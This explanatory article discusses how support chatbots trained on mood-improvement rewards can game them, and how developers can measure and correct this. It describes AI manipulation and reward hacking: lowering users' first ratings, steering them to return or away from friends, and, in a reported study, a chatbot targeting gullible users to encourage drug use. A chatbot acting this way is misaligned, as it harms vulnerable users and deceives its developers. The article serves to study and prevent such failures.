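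A chatbot can also influence who uses it and when. Someone who starts at 3 but usually feels like a 6 can add up to 3 points to the reward just by returning to their usual level. The chatbot might invite users to return whenever things get bad but give them little reason to return on a good day, or discourage them from turning to friends. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, class outputs that steer users towards prolonged or repeated interaction as a form of manipulation. This behaviour raises the chatbot's score if the developer counts later conversations towards the reward, or compares versions of the chatbot by the average improvement of whoever uses them.

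Users who are already doing well can add less to the score, since a user at 9 on a ten-point scale can rise by only 1. Half a point of real help would still add half a point, so if a chatbot could treat every user separately, the score would give no reason to neglect these users. Neglect becomes likely when users compete for something limited, such as reminders or a human coach's time. The score also gives no credit for prevention. Keeping someone at 6 who would otherwise have fallen to 4 adds nothing, but helping them back to 6 after the fall adds 2 points.

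### A user who keeps falling back

Suppose a user opens the app with a mood rating of 3, feels better while talking and leaves with a 6, then falls back to 3 before the next conversation. Each conversation adds 3 points to the score, so ten conversations add 30, although the user ends where they began. The chatbot may even have caused every rise.

The table compares this user with three others over ten conversations and the period after each one. The last user gains 1 point in every conversation and loses 1.5 points after it.

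| User | Mood at start | Mood at end | Total change during conversations | Total change after conversations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling back | 3 | 3 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovers in the first conversation and stays well | 3 | 6 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Slowly gets worse | 6 | 1 | +10 | −15 | −5 |

A developer who counts only the changes during conversations would give the chatbot ten times as many points for the first user as for the one who recovered for good, and would give it 10 points even for the user who declined from 6 to 1.

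Counting the falls corrects this. If s₁ is the user's mood at the start of the first conversation, e₁ their mood at its end, and so on for n conversations, the sum is

(e₁ − s₁) + (s₂ − e₁) + (e₂ − s₂) + … + (sₙ₊₁ − eₙ) = sₙ₊₁ − s₁.

If the score adds up mood changes both during and between conversations, every rating except the first and last cancels out, leaving final mood minus initial mood. Lowering the rating at the start of a later conversation no longer raises the score, because the point gained in that conversation is lost in the interval before it. But lowering the first rating still raises the score, because no interval comes before it.

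Final minus initial mood has other limits as a measure of help. It still includes natural recovery, and it ignores relief along the way, even though an evening spent at 6 instead of 3 is worth something to the user. The developer also needs ratings from between conversations, because if a user leaves for good after a conversation that ended at 6, the record may never show any later fall in mood.

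### Potential-based reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s. A program learns slowly if it is rewarded only for reaching its goal, so developers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In one well-known case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses of the wrong form and showed which form avoids them.

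The safe form assigns each state a number, its potential Φ. For a step from state s to the next state s′, the bonus is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Adding this bonus to an existing reward does not change which policies are best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition: each step takes back the potential that the step before it added.

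For a support chatbot, the potential could be the user's mood. Suppose γ is 0.9, so each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. A rise from 3 to 6 then earns 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. The fall back to 3 earns 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3, which counts as −2.97 because it comes one step later. The cycle's total is −0.57, the same as if the user had stayed at 3 for both steps. With plain subtraction, which leaves γ out of the bonus, the rise would earn 3 and the fall would count as −2.7. Each cycle would then gain 0.3, which can make it worthwhile again.

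The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The bonus has exactly this form, with the same discount factor that the training uses.
- Every step counts, including the time between conversations. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a cycle can still earn a positive bonus. A developer who trains on each conversation separately therefore gets no protection.
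- If the task continues indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. If it ends, the potential at the end is zero, or at least does not depend on what the chatbot did.
- The first potential is fixed before the chatbot acts. Otherwise the chatbot can still gain by lowering it.

According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential does not change which policies are best, however inaccurate it is and even if it changes during training.

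However, a bonus that meets all these conditions can't be a chatbot's only reward. Once the final potential is set to zero, every policy gets the same total bonus from a given starting mood, whether or not it helps the user. The bonus can only speed up learning towards some other goal. If the developer keeps the final mood in the sum, the chatbot does have a goal, but it can raise its reward by influencing when or how the user gives the final rating.

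*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to emotional support. One language model played the user, and another judged how far three kinds of need for empathy remained unmet. The chatbot's reward for each turn was how much closer the user moved to having all three needs met. This training raised one small model's score on a test of empathetic conversation by 42.5 points.

MICA counts setbacks within a conversation as well as gains, and the scenario sets the user's starting state, so the chatbot can't lower that state. MICA's reward leaves out the discount factor, so it matches the safe form only if later turns count as much as earlier ones. Part of the training signal scores each turn only by its immediate effect, so a reply could earn credit for an improvement that disappears one turn later. The simulation also leaves out the time between conversations, when a real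 user would get worse again.

### US care providers paid for improvement

Public services have long rewarded measured improvement, and their records show how people respond when they can influence the first score. MedPAC advises the US Congress on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its *Payment issues in post-acute care* (2019) examines rehabilitation hospitals, nursing facilities and home health agencies, where staff rate how well patients can walk, eat and use the toilet. A low rating on admission can bring a higher payment and leaves more room to show improvement by discharge.

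MedPAC compared how consecutive providers rated the same patients in assessments no more than three days apart. Among 17,930 patients who went from a rehabilitation hospital to a home health agency in 2017, the agency rated 66% at least two levels lower on a five-level scale than the hospital had, and almost none at least two levels higher. The two services use different questionnaires, but MedPAC expected those differences to make the agencies' ratings higher, because the hospitals record a patient's worst performance over several days.

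Higher payments for patients with low function could explain much of this gap, even without any reward for improvement. A second comparison comes closer to testing the effect of rewarding improvement, because it used identical questions that affected providers' published quality scores but not their payments at the time. Among 31,185 patients who moved from a rehabilitation hospital to a nursing facility, 44% received a lower rating on arrival and 10% a higher one. The hospital may have rated patients too high at discharge, the facility may have rated them too low on arrival, or both. Some patients may also have got worse after the move.

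Between 2014 and 2017, home health agencies reported that more of their patients had improved at bathing, walking and getting in and out of bed, but the share of patients admitted to hospital stayed about the same and emergency visits rose slightly. Reported gains were larger in states where Medicare tied part of the agencies' payments to quality measures, including improvement in function. An evaluator concluded that changes in how agencies recorded patients' condition explained at least part of the reported gains, although some of those changes could have made the records more accurate.

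These records are consistently biased in providers' favor, but MedPAC only infers that incentives caused the bias. It also describes an exception, a study of nursing facilities that found strong signs that they provided extra therapy to raise their payments, but no evidence that they recorded patients as less able than they were.

### Baseline tests in English schools

In 2014, England's Department for Education planned to judge primary schools by pupils' progress from a test at age 4 or 5 to the end of primary school. A low first score would make later progress look larger, so schools had an incentive to score pupils low. The department's *Reception baseline research* (2015) reports a randomised trial of whether schools would do this. Researchers told some of the 153 schools that the first test would be used to hold them to account, and the others that it was only for teaching and learning.

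Pupils in the accountability group scored 61.8 on average, 2.7 marks lower than the 64.5 in the other group. Gaming would produce a difference in this direction. But pupils in the same school tend to have similar scores, and after allowing for this, the confidence interval ran from 6.2 marks lower to 0.8 marks higher.

Independent testers later retested 250 pupils. If schools had held down the first scores by 2.7 marks without affecting what children knew, the accountability group should have gained about 2.7 marks more than the other group. It gained only 0.6 more, but the sample was too small to settle whether schools had deliberately kept the first scores low, so this remains a suspicion.

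Schools may be more tempted to change the date of a test than to mark it harshly. Lynch, Bamforth and Sims (2015) surveyed staff from 296 schools for *Reception baseline research*. They found that 27% of schools would definitely hold the new test earlier than their previous assessments and another 29% might, which would give children less time to learn before it. Only a small minority expected to mark more cautiously to keep scores low. These were plans for a new policy, and some schools may have had other reasons for testing early.

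### Recovery targets in NHS Talking Therapies

In England's public talking-therapy services, patients fill in the questionnaires themselves, so staff have less control over the first score, but services can still influence which patients they treat. *Incentives in Healthcare Systems* analysed 7,064 cases from one service and found that the definition of success determines which patients are most likely to succeed.

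| Depression at start | Share who recovered | Share who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe | 22.9% | 40.6% |

Recovery is easier for someone who starts just above the cutoffs, while reliable improvement, which in this analysis required large falls on both questionnaires, is easier for someone who starts with high scores. A service therefore has a reason to favour milder cases if it is paid for recovery, and severe ones if it is paid for reliable improvement.

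Under payment rules that took effect in April 2018, services earned the symptom-based part of their payment only for patients who reliably improved, and earned it in full only if those patients also recovered. According to the analysis, such an incentive can work without managers being aware of it, because a service can drift, through trial and improvement, towards patients who bring success. A chatbot's policy could drift in the same way.

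The recovery target also gives services a reason to prefer a slightly worse first score near the cutoff. NHS (2025) statistics, which put the recovery rate at 50.1% for July 2025, count only people whose first scores made them clinical cases. Someone whose anxiety score is below the cutoff can count as a recovery if their PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9, but not if it starts at 9. The analysed cases date from 2009 to 2012, before the payment rules, so they show the incentive but provide no evidence that services made first scores worse in response.

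### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Language models can learn to influence the people whose feedback rewards them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as wanting to use drugs, and rated it highly if it supported those urges. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage the harmful behaviour.

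The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information that suggested they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving most other users appropriate advice. Adding safety examples to the training and filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

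The experiment shows that a reward can produce targeted manipulation, but the researchers had built simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. It also did not test baseline lowering, because the reward was a rating with no starting score subtracted. Making a user feel worse beforehand would not have earned a higher reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project at Meta that used reactions from real people. The team trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions as part of a chatbot's reward. In a live randomised test, the version whose reward gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version trained without that reward. Its tone also became more positive, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

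When training on real users' feedback put too much weight on hearts, the model began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used the heart to end a conversation warmly, so a cheerful goodbye could earn one without making the rest of the conversation more useful. Here too, the reward did not include a starting score that the model could lower.

No published study appears to have observed a deployed chatbot increasing its reward by lowering users' first ratings. This is only weak reassurance, because deployed chatbots may not be trained with a reward for improvement from the first rating, and without one, lowering that rating would not increase the reward. The available accounts of Ash's training, for example, do not describe such a reward. A developer who uses one could test for the problem by randomly assigning new users to the chatbot from before or after a round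 of training. If users of the newer version gave lower first ratings but no higher later ratings, any increase in reward would come from the lower baseline alone.

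## Corrections to the measurement and the reward

A developer can keep natural recovery out of a chatbot's score in two ways. One is to estimate the recovery and subtract it, which requires assumptions about why people came and how they would have done without the chatbot. The other is to randomly assign who gets the chatbot, or which version they get, so that natural recovery is the same on average in both groups. Random assignment needs far fewer assumptions, but it only shows whether one of the assigned options is better than another.

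### Several measurements before use begins

Measuring people again before they start using the chatbot shows how much they have already recovered from a low point. In the mood model used earlier, someone whose usual mood is 6 arrives at 3 and has recovered to 4.9 two weeks later. If they started using the chatbot then, their expected improvement without any help would be 0.9 points over the next four weeks, compared with 2.6 over the four weeks after arrival.

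Averaging several early scores also reduces regression to the mean. If single scores correlate at ρ and their temporary parts are unrelated, people chosen for a high average of k scores keep a fraction

kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

of their distance from the population mean. With a ρ of 0.6, they keep 60% with one score, 75% with two and 82% with three. A group that starts 5.7 points above the mean on the PHQ-9 would then fall by 2.3, 1.4 or 1.0 points. Scores taken a few days apart help less, because the same bad fortnight affects all of them.

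A multiple-baseline design adds a staggered start. Everyone begins rating their mood on the same day, but each person gets the app on a randomly chosen date. If distress falls soon after each person gets the app, whatever the date, a shared outside event is unlikely to be the cause.

Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik (2021), in *Smartphone Psychological Therapy During COVID-19*, tested five mental-health apps. Thirty-nine Australians with mild to moderate anxiety or depression texted a daily distress rating. They all began on 30 January 2020 and received their apps in random order over the next four weeks. Among the 29 who finished, distress was already falling significantly in two people before they had the app, and rising significantly in two others. One of the two who were improving kept improving with the app, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have made all of that later improvement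 look like the app's effect.

The design risks losing participants, because they must wait and keep answering. Ten dropped out, seven of them before they received an app. The design also leaves no comparison once everyone has started. Australia's pandemic restrictions came in March, when no participant was still waiting, so the study could not show how people without an app would have coped with them.

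### Adjusting for the starting score

Analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, compares the later scores of two groups while allowing for their starting scores. Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, give the equation

later score = constant + a × starting score + b × group,

where group is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others. The data determine a, which shows how much of a difference at the start remains later, and b, which is the estimated effect of treatment. Analysing raw change amounts to fixing a at 1, as if starting differences persisted in full. Comparing later scores alone fixes it at 0, as if they vanished.

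Suppose that in a trial of a useless chatbot, the chatbot group happens to start with an average PHQ-9 score of 17 and the control group with 16. With a population mean of 8 and a correlation of 0.6 between baseline and later scores, the groups should later average 13.4 and 12.8. Comparing the later scores makes the chatbot look harmful by 0.6 points, while comparing the changes, −3.6 and −3.2, makes it look helpful by 0.4. ANCOVA adjusts for the 0.6 points of the baseline difference that should remain and correctly finds no effect.

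Egbewale, Lewis and Sim (2014), in *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, measured such errors in 126,000 simulated trials. Some of these trials had 64 people per group, a true benefit of 0.5 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5 between baseline and later scores. When the groups' baseline scores differed by an amount that chance would match or exceed about one time in twenty, the change-score estimate differed from the ANCOVA estimate by 0.17 standard deviations. ANCOVA also needs fewer people. According to Vickers and Altman, a trial with a correlation of 0.6 needs 85 patients if it compares later scores, 68 if it compares change scores and 54 if it uses ANCOVA.

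All of this assumes a comparison group. In a single-group study everyone has the chatbot, so b cannot be estimated, and adjusting for the starting score only shows which users improved more than others.

### Subtracting a predicted recovery

If records exist of similar people who did not use the chatbot, a developer can predict each user's later score without it and reward only the difference:

reward = later wellbeing − predicted wellbeing without the chatbot.

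A trial's control group can supply the prediction. Vickers and Altman use the example of a trial in which 52 patients with shoulder pain received either real or sham acupuncture and rated their pain and function on a 100-point scale, where higher is better. A patient who starts at 50 should later score 72.2 with real acupuncture and 59.5 with sham acupuncture. The lower score is the forecast for a patient who receives the sham treatment, and a patient who receives nothing might do worse. A forecast for chatbot users likewise depends on what the comparison group received.

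The correction fails when the recovery rate comes from a different population than the chatbot's users. People who start at 16 on the PHQ-9 should later average 12.8 if their population averages 8 and the correlation between the two scores is 0.6. If the users' population instead averages 12, with the same correlation, they should average 14.4. Expecting 12.8 from these users would make a chatbot with no effect appear to raise their scores by 1.6 points. Applying recovery rates from people with persistent depression to users in a brief crisis would cause the opposite error, again crediting the chatbot with recovery that would have happened without it.

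An inaccurate forecast can also distort comparisons between replies. In the calming and planning example, users who start at 3 recover by 1.5 points. If the forecast allows for only 1 point, the other half point stays in their reward. Most of these users get calming replies, so even if neither style has any effect, the average reward is 0.4 for calming and 0.1 for planning. This false gap of 0.3 is smaller than the original 0.9, but it doesn't shrink with more data.

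### Matched non-users and Lord's paradox

When no trial exists, a developer might compare users with non-users who had similar starting scores. This removes the recovery the two groups share, but not differences in why their scores were low, what other help they had and how much they wanted to change. The groups' starting scores must also overlap, since a developer can't match users who start at 2 if no non-user scores that low.

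Even when everyone has two scores, the result can depend on the choice of analysis. Suppose chatbot users have an average mood of 4 and non-users have an average of 6, and neither average changes over a month. Comparing change scores shows no effect. But if scores within each group correlate at 0.6, a user who starts at 5 can expect to end at 4.6, and a non-user who starts at 5 can expect to end at 5.4. ANCOVA, which compares people with the same starting score, therefore estimates that the chatbot lowers mood by 0.8 points.

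This is Lord's paradox, which Frederick Lord described in 1967 using two imaginary statisticians who studied students' weight over a year at university. Either answer can be correct here, because the same scores fit both. If users' mood is always lower and would have stayed at 4, the chatbot had no effect. If they are ordinary members of the same population who joined during a dip, they should have recovered to 4.8 without help, and the chatbot left them 0.8 points lower than they would have been.

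Researchers disagree about whether to adjust for baseline scores when comparing change between groups. *Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies* (2021) describes simulated groups of 200 people whose averages differed widely at the start and did not truly change. Change scores correctly showed no clear difference, but ANCOVA, which adjusts for the baseline, gave a difference of −4.5 (confidence interval −8.6 to −0.4). The article recommends adjusting in randomised trials only. Senn, in *Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited*, rejects the claim that ANCOVA is biased whenever groups start unequal. A review cited in *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* found that 77% of such studies in leading psychology journals adjusted for the starting score.

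*Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) simulates a case in which change scores fail. Boys were about 12 kg heavier than girls at both the start and the end of the year, and being male added 6 kg to final weight among students with the same starting weight. Change scores gave an effect of 0 kg. ANCOVA gave the correct 6.0 kg when starting weight was measured exactly, 7.8 kg when it was measured with error, and 7.0 kg with the average of two such measurements.

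The gap between the groups was stable in both simulations. In the 2021 example, the groups already differed, and no further cause was needed to maintain the difference. In the later one, the gap persisted because the cause under study kept acting. Change scores give the right answer only if the groups would have moved in parallel without the treatment, and Tennant and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the starting score influences who receives the treatment.

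People who seek help in a crisis use the chatbot because they feel low, and even without it they would probably have improved more than non-users. Adjusting for initial mood is therefore the better choice, provided the developer also measures other reasons for joining, such as a recent breakup. Adjustment can mislead if users have had lower moods than non-users for years. To tell the two situations apart, the developer needs several mood measurements from before users joined.

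### Random assignment to no chatbot

Random assignment makes those reasons similar on average between the groups, including the reasons nobody measured. The developer needs people who agree to be assigned at random, and must measure both groups on the same dates, including those who stop using the chatbot. As in the trials described earlier, the difference between the groups then excludes natural recovery but can include the effects of expectation and waiting. Control participants may also use another chatbot, in which case the trial measures the benefit compared with what they used instead.

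Some researchers test each group's improvement separately and conclude that a treatment works if only the treated group improved significantly. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, showed that this can raise the false positive rate from the usual 5% to 50% with two groups and 75% with three. The rate is highest when each group has an even chance of improving significantly, because only one of two identical groups will then do so half the time. Regression to the mean can easily create such improvements in groups chosen for high scores, so researchers should test the difference between the groups directly.

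### Random assignment between two versions

A developer can instead give everyone a chatbot and randomly assign the version. The recovery that both groups share cancels out when the developer compares their results, however large it is. This is enough to choose the better version, but it can't show whether either version is better than no chatbot.

Suppose PHQ-9 scores fall by 4 points with version A and 3 with version B. If they would have fallen by 2 points without a chatbot, A helps by 2 points and B by 1. If they would have fallen by 5, both versions reduce the improvement, A by 1 point and B by 2. The trial data are the same in both cases, and A is better than B in both. A developer could therefore release a series of versions, each better than the last, that are all worse than no chatbot.

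The ChatGPT trial by Phang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, so it can show whether voice or text led to more loneliness. Participants as a whole became less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Phang and colleagues list such a group among the things they would add if they ran the trial again.

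*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compares versions of the chatbot Ash in simulation. It holds the opening and the simulated user fixed and changes only the chatbot's policy, so differences between users cancel out. Because too few people complete the questionnaires to train on symptom change, the training uses a model's prediction of whether the user will return, combined with signals related to wellbeing that limit how the chatbot can raise that prediction. The comparison can show which policy scores better on these measures. But a person may return because they are still struggling, and the simulation has no comparison group without the chatbot.

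### Comparing replies given in the same state

Reinforcement learning can similarly compare individual replies given in the same state. The chatbot tries different replies to learn which work, and *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) likens this exploration to randomisation in medicine.

In the calming and planning example, planning leads by 0.5 points whether users start at 3 or 6. A training program can find this lead by subtracting a baseline from each reward, which here means the average reward the current policy earns from a given state. The remainder is called the advantage.

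| Mood at start | Style | Average reward | Baseline for that mood | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Calming | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Planning | 2.0 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| 6 | Calming | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 6 | Planning | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

Training on these advantages would make planning more common at both starting moods. A model trained on many users can predict the baseline from the conversation so far, so each user needs only one reply per message.

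Another method reweights old conversations so that less likely replies count more. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* compares this method to the analysis of observational data. A planning reply to a user who starts at 3 had a 20% chance, so it counts four times as much as a calming reply with an 80% chance. The weighted averages are 0.75 for calming and 1.25 for planning, which restores the half-point difference. The developer must have recorded the probabilities, and both styles must have been possible in each state. If the chatbot had never given planning replies to users who start at 3, no weighting could show how well those replies would have worked.

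An advantage still only compares replies with each other. If both styles made every user 1 point worse, all the rewards and baselines in the table would fall by 1 and the advantages would stay the same. Training would choose the less harmful style, and the advantages would not show that not replying would have been better.

Errors in the recorded starting mood can also bias the result. Suppose neither style has any effect, the chatbot judges mood correctly from people's messages, and the app records the wrong one of the two starting moods for one user in five. Among users recorded at 3, a larger share of the planning group than of the calming group really started at 6, so the planning group ends at a higher average mood (5.25, compared with 4.59). Planning also appears 0.66 points better among users recorded at 6. Adjusting for the inaccurate score therefore wrongly favours planning, whereas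 raw change wrongly favoured calming by 0.9 points.

This bias would disappear if the chatbot chose its style from the recorded rating alone, because people with the same rating would then have the same chance of each style. A baseline should therefore use everything that influenced the choice of reply. For a language model, that is mostly the conversation text, which the developer already has.

### Separating a reply's effect from luck

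Even with a correct baseline, the reward still depends a great deal on chance. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because a new teammate is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce her mistakes, because a baseline set before the game, when she did not know the teammate's ability, would predict only an even chance of winning. A baseline that takes that ability into account afterwards would predict a win, so Alice would get little credit for it.

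For a support chatbot, the equivalent might be good news that a user receives between the two questionnaires. If people with such news usually gain 2 extra points, subtracting those points gives a clearer estimate of the reply's effect. But the later information must not depend on the reply. If the chatbot encouraged the user to apply for a job and they got it, subtracting the job's benefit would remove part of the reply's effect. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a hindsight baseline adds no bias when the extra information is independent of the action, given the state. They also train models to extract such information, since developers often can't tell which events the action influenced.

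In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) use a small game to test the separation of skill from luck. The first move leads either to a branch where the last move decides whether the player wins or to one where a coin toss does. An ordinary advantage correctly gives the last move no credit when a coin decides the result, but it gives the first move the same credit in both branches, because a player who moves at random wins half the time in either. Li and colleagues argue that the move towards the branch where skill matters deserves more credit, since it makes a better result possible.

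The method replaces some of the moves, simulates how the game would have gone, and averages each move's contribution over different combinations of replacements. It learned faster than earlier methods in small test environments. A developer can't replay a user's month with a different reply on the second day, so using the method with people would require a model of how they recover. Any mistake in that model could again give a reply credit for a recovery it didn't cause.

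A more modest approach uses measurements taken along the way. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that suggests physical activity and divides each weekly outcome among 12 decisions, based on what happened after each one. A chatbot could use daily mood ratings in the same way. Those ratings also rise during natural recovery, so the developer would still need to subtract the rise expected for each user.

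### When the chatbot has influenced the starting score

All these adjustments rely on a starting score measured before the person used the chatbot. If the first questionnaire comes after the first conversation, as it did in the Ash study that had no symptom cutoff, the score may include some of the chatbot's effect, and adjusting for the score would remove that part of the effect from the estimate.

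*Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (Tennant, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated data on waist size and insulin to show how adjusting for a starting measurement can hide part of an effect. In one scenario, a larger waist raised later insulin by 0.20 units, of which 0.15 came through insulin at the start. Adjusting for starting insulin leaves 0.05, a quarter of the total. The same kind of adjustment could understate the effect of a chatbot that provides most of its benefit in the first conversation.

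Adjustment also only partly protects against lowered first ratings. Suppose an opening question leads a user who would have answered 3 to answer 2, without changing how they feel. Their usual mood is 6 and they later score 4.5. The raw change is then 2.5 points instead of 1.5. If half the gap between the first rating and the usual mood normally closes, the forecast from the false score is 4 instead of 4.5, so the chatbot still gets credit for half a point.

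The developer can avoid both problems by collecting the first rating before the chatbot's first message. If it is too late for that, as with existing users, the developer can randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot and compare only their later scores. This comparison needs more people, but lowering the starting score can't improve a version's result.

### Withholding support from people in crisis

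The strongest evidence that a chatbot helps comes from comparing its users with a control group that does not receive it, but for crisis-timed users this means refusing support when they ask for it. About a third of the people in the crisis survey described earlier had no professional or friend available at the time. But before a trial nobody knows whether the chatbot would help or harm the control group, and releasing it untested to everyone also exposes people to risk. This uncertainty can justify random assignment for people with mild or moderate distress, but not leaving someone at immediate risk of suicide without help, whichever group they are in.

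Marshall and colleagues excluded people with severe symptoms or current suicidal thoughts. Everyone who stayed in the study through the waiting period received an app, and the researchers monitored the daily ratings so they could stop the intervention or arrange crisis support, which no participant needed. Excluding people at higher risk limits what a study can show, because they may be the ones whose scores would change most without treatment.

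Delayed access is easier to accept than no access, but most of the recovery in the mood model happens within four weeks, so a four-week wait would withhold the chatbot during most of the period when it could relieve distress. A one-week wait would withhold it for less time, but the trial could then measure only the first week's benefit. Delay may also slow recovery, although the evidence is disputed.

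An active control group gets something immediately, such as a mood diary, contact details for crisis services or a simpler chatbot. This is kinder and removes more of the effect of expectation, but the comparison only measures whether one product works better than the other. If both groups improve equally, both products may have helped or neither may have, as with the emergency workers who received either a full app or its mood tracker.

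An experiment needs users' consent even if everyone in it gets a chatbot. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and choose to take part. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that tries out replies during training. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* notes that chatbot engineers can experiment more freely than developers of clinical tools because the stakes are often lower, but it excludes conversations that involve healthcare or major life advice. A support chatbot should therefore choose at random only between replies that clinicians consider acceptable for that user.

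A developer can also reduce the number of people who go without a chatbot by using a delayed-access group in only one trial, to test whether the first version helps. Later versions can then be compared with the first. If the first version lowers PHQ-9 scores by 2 points more than no chatbot, and a second version lowers them by another point, the second version's benefit is about 3 points. These figures can be added only if the users in both comparisons are similar. A version tested on volunteers with moderate symptoms may not have the same 2-point benefit among people who open the app during a crisis.
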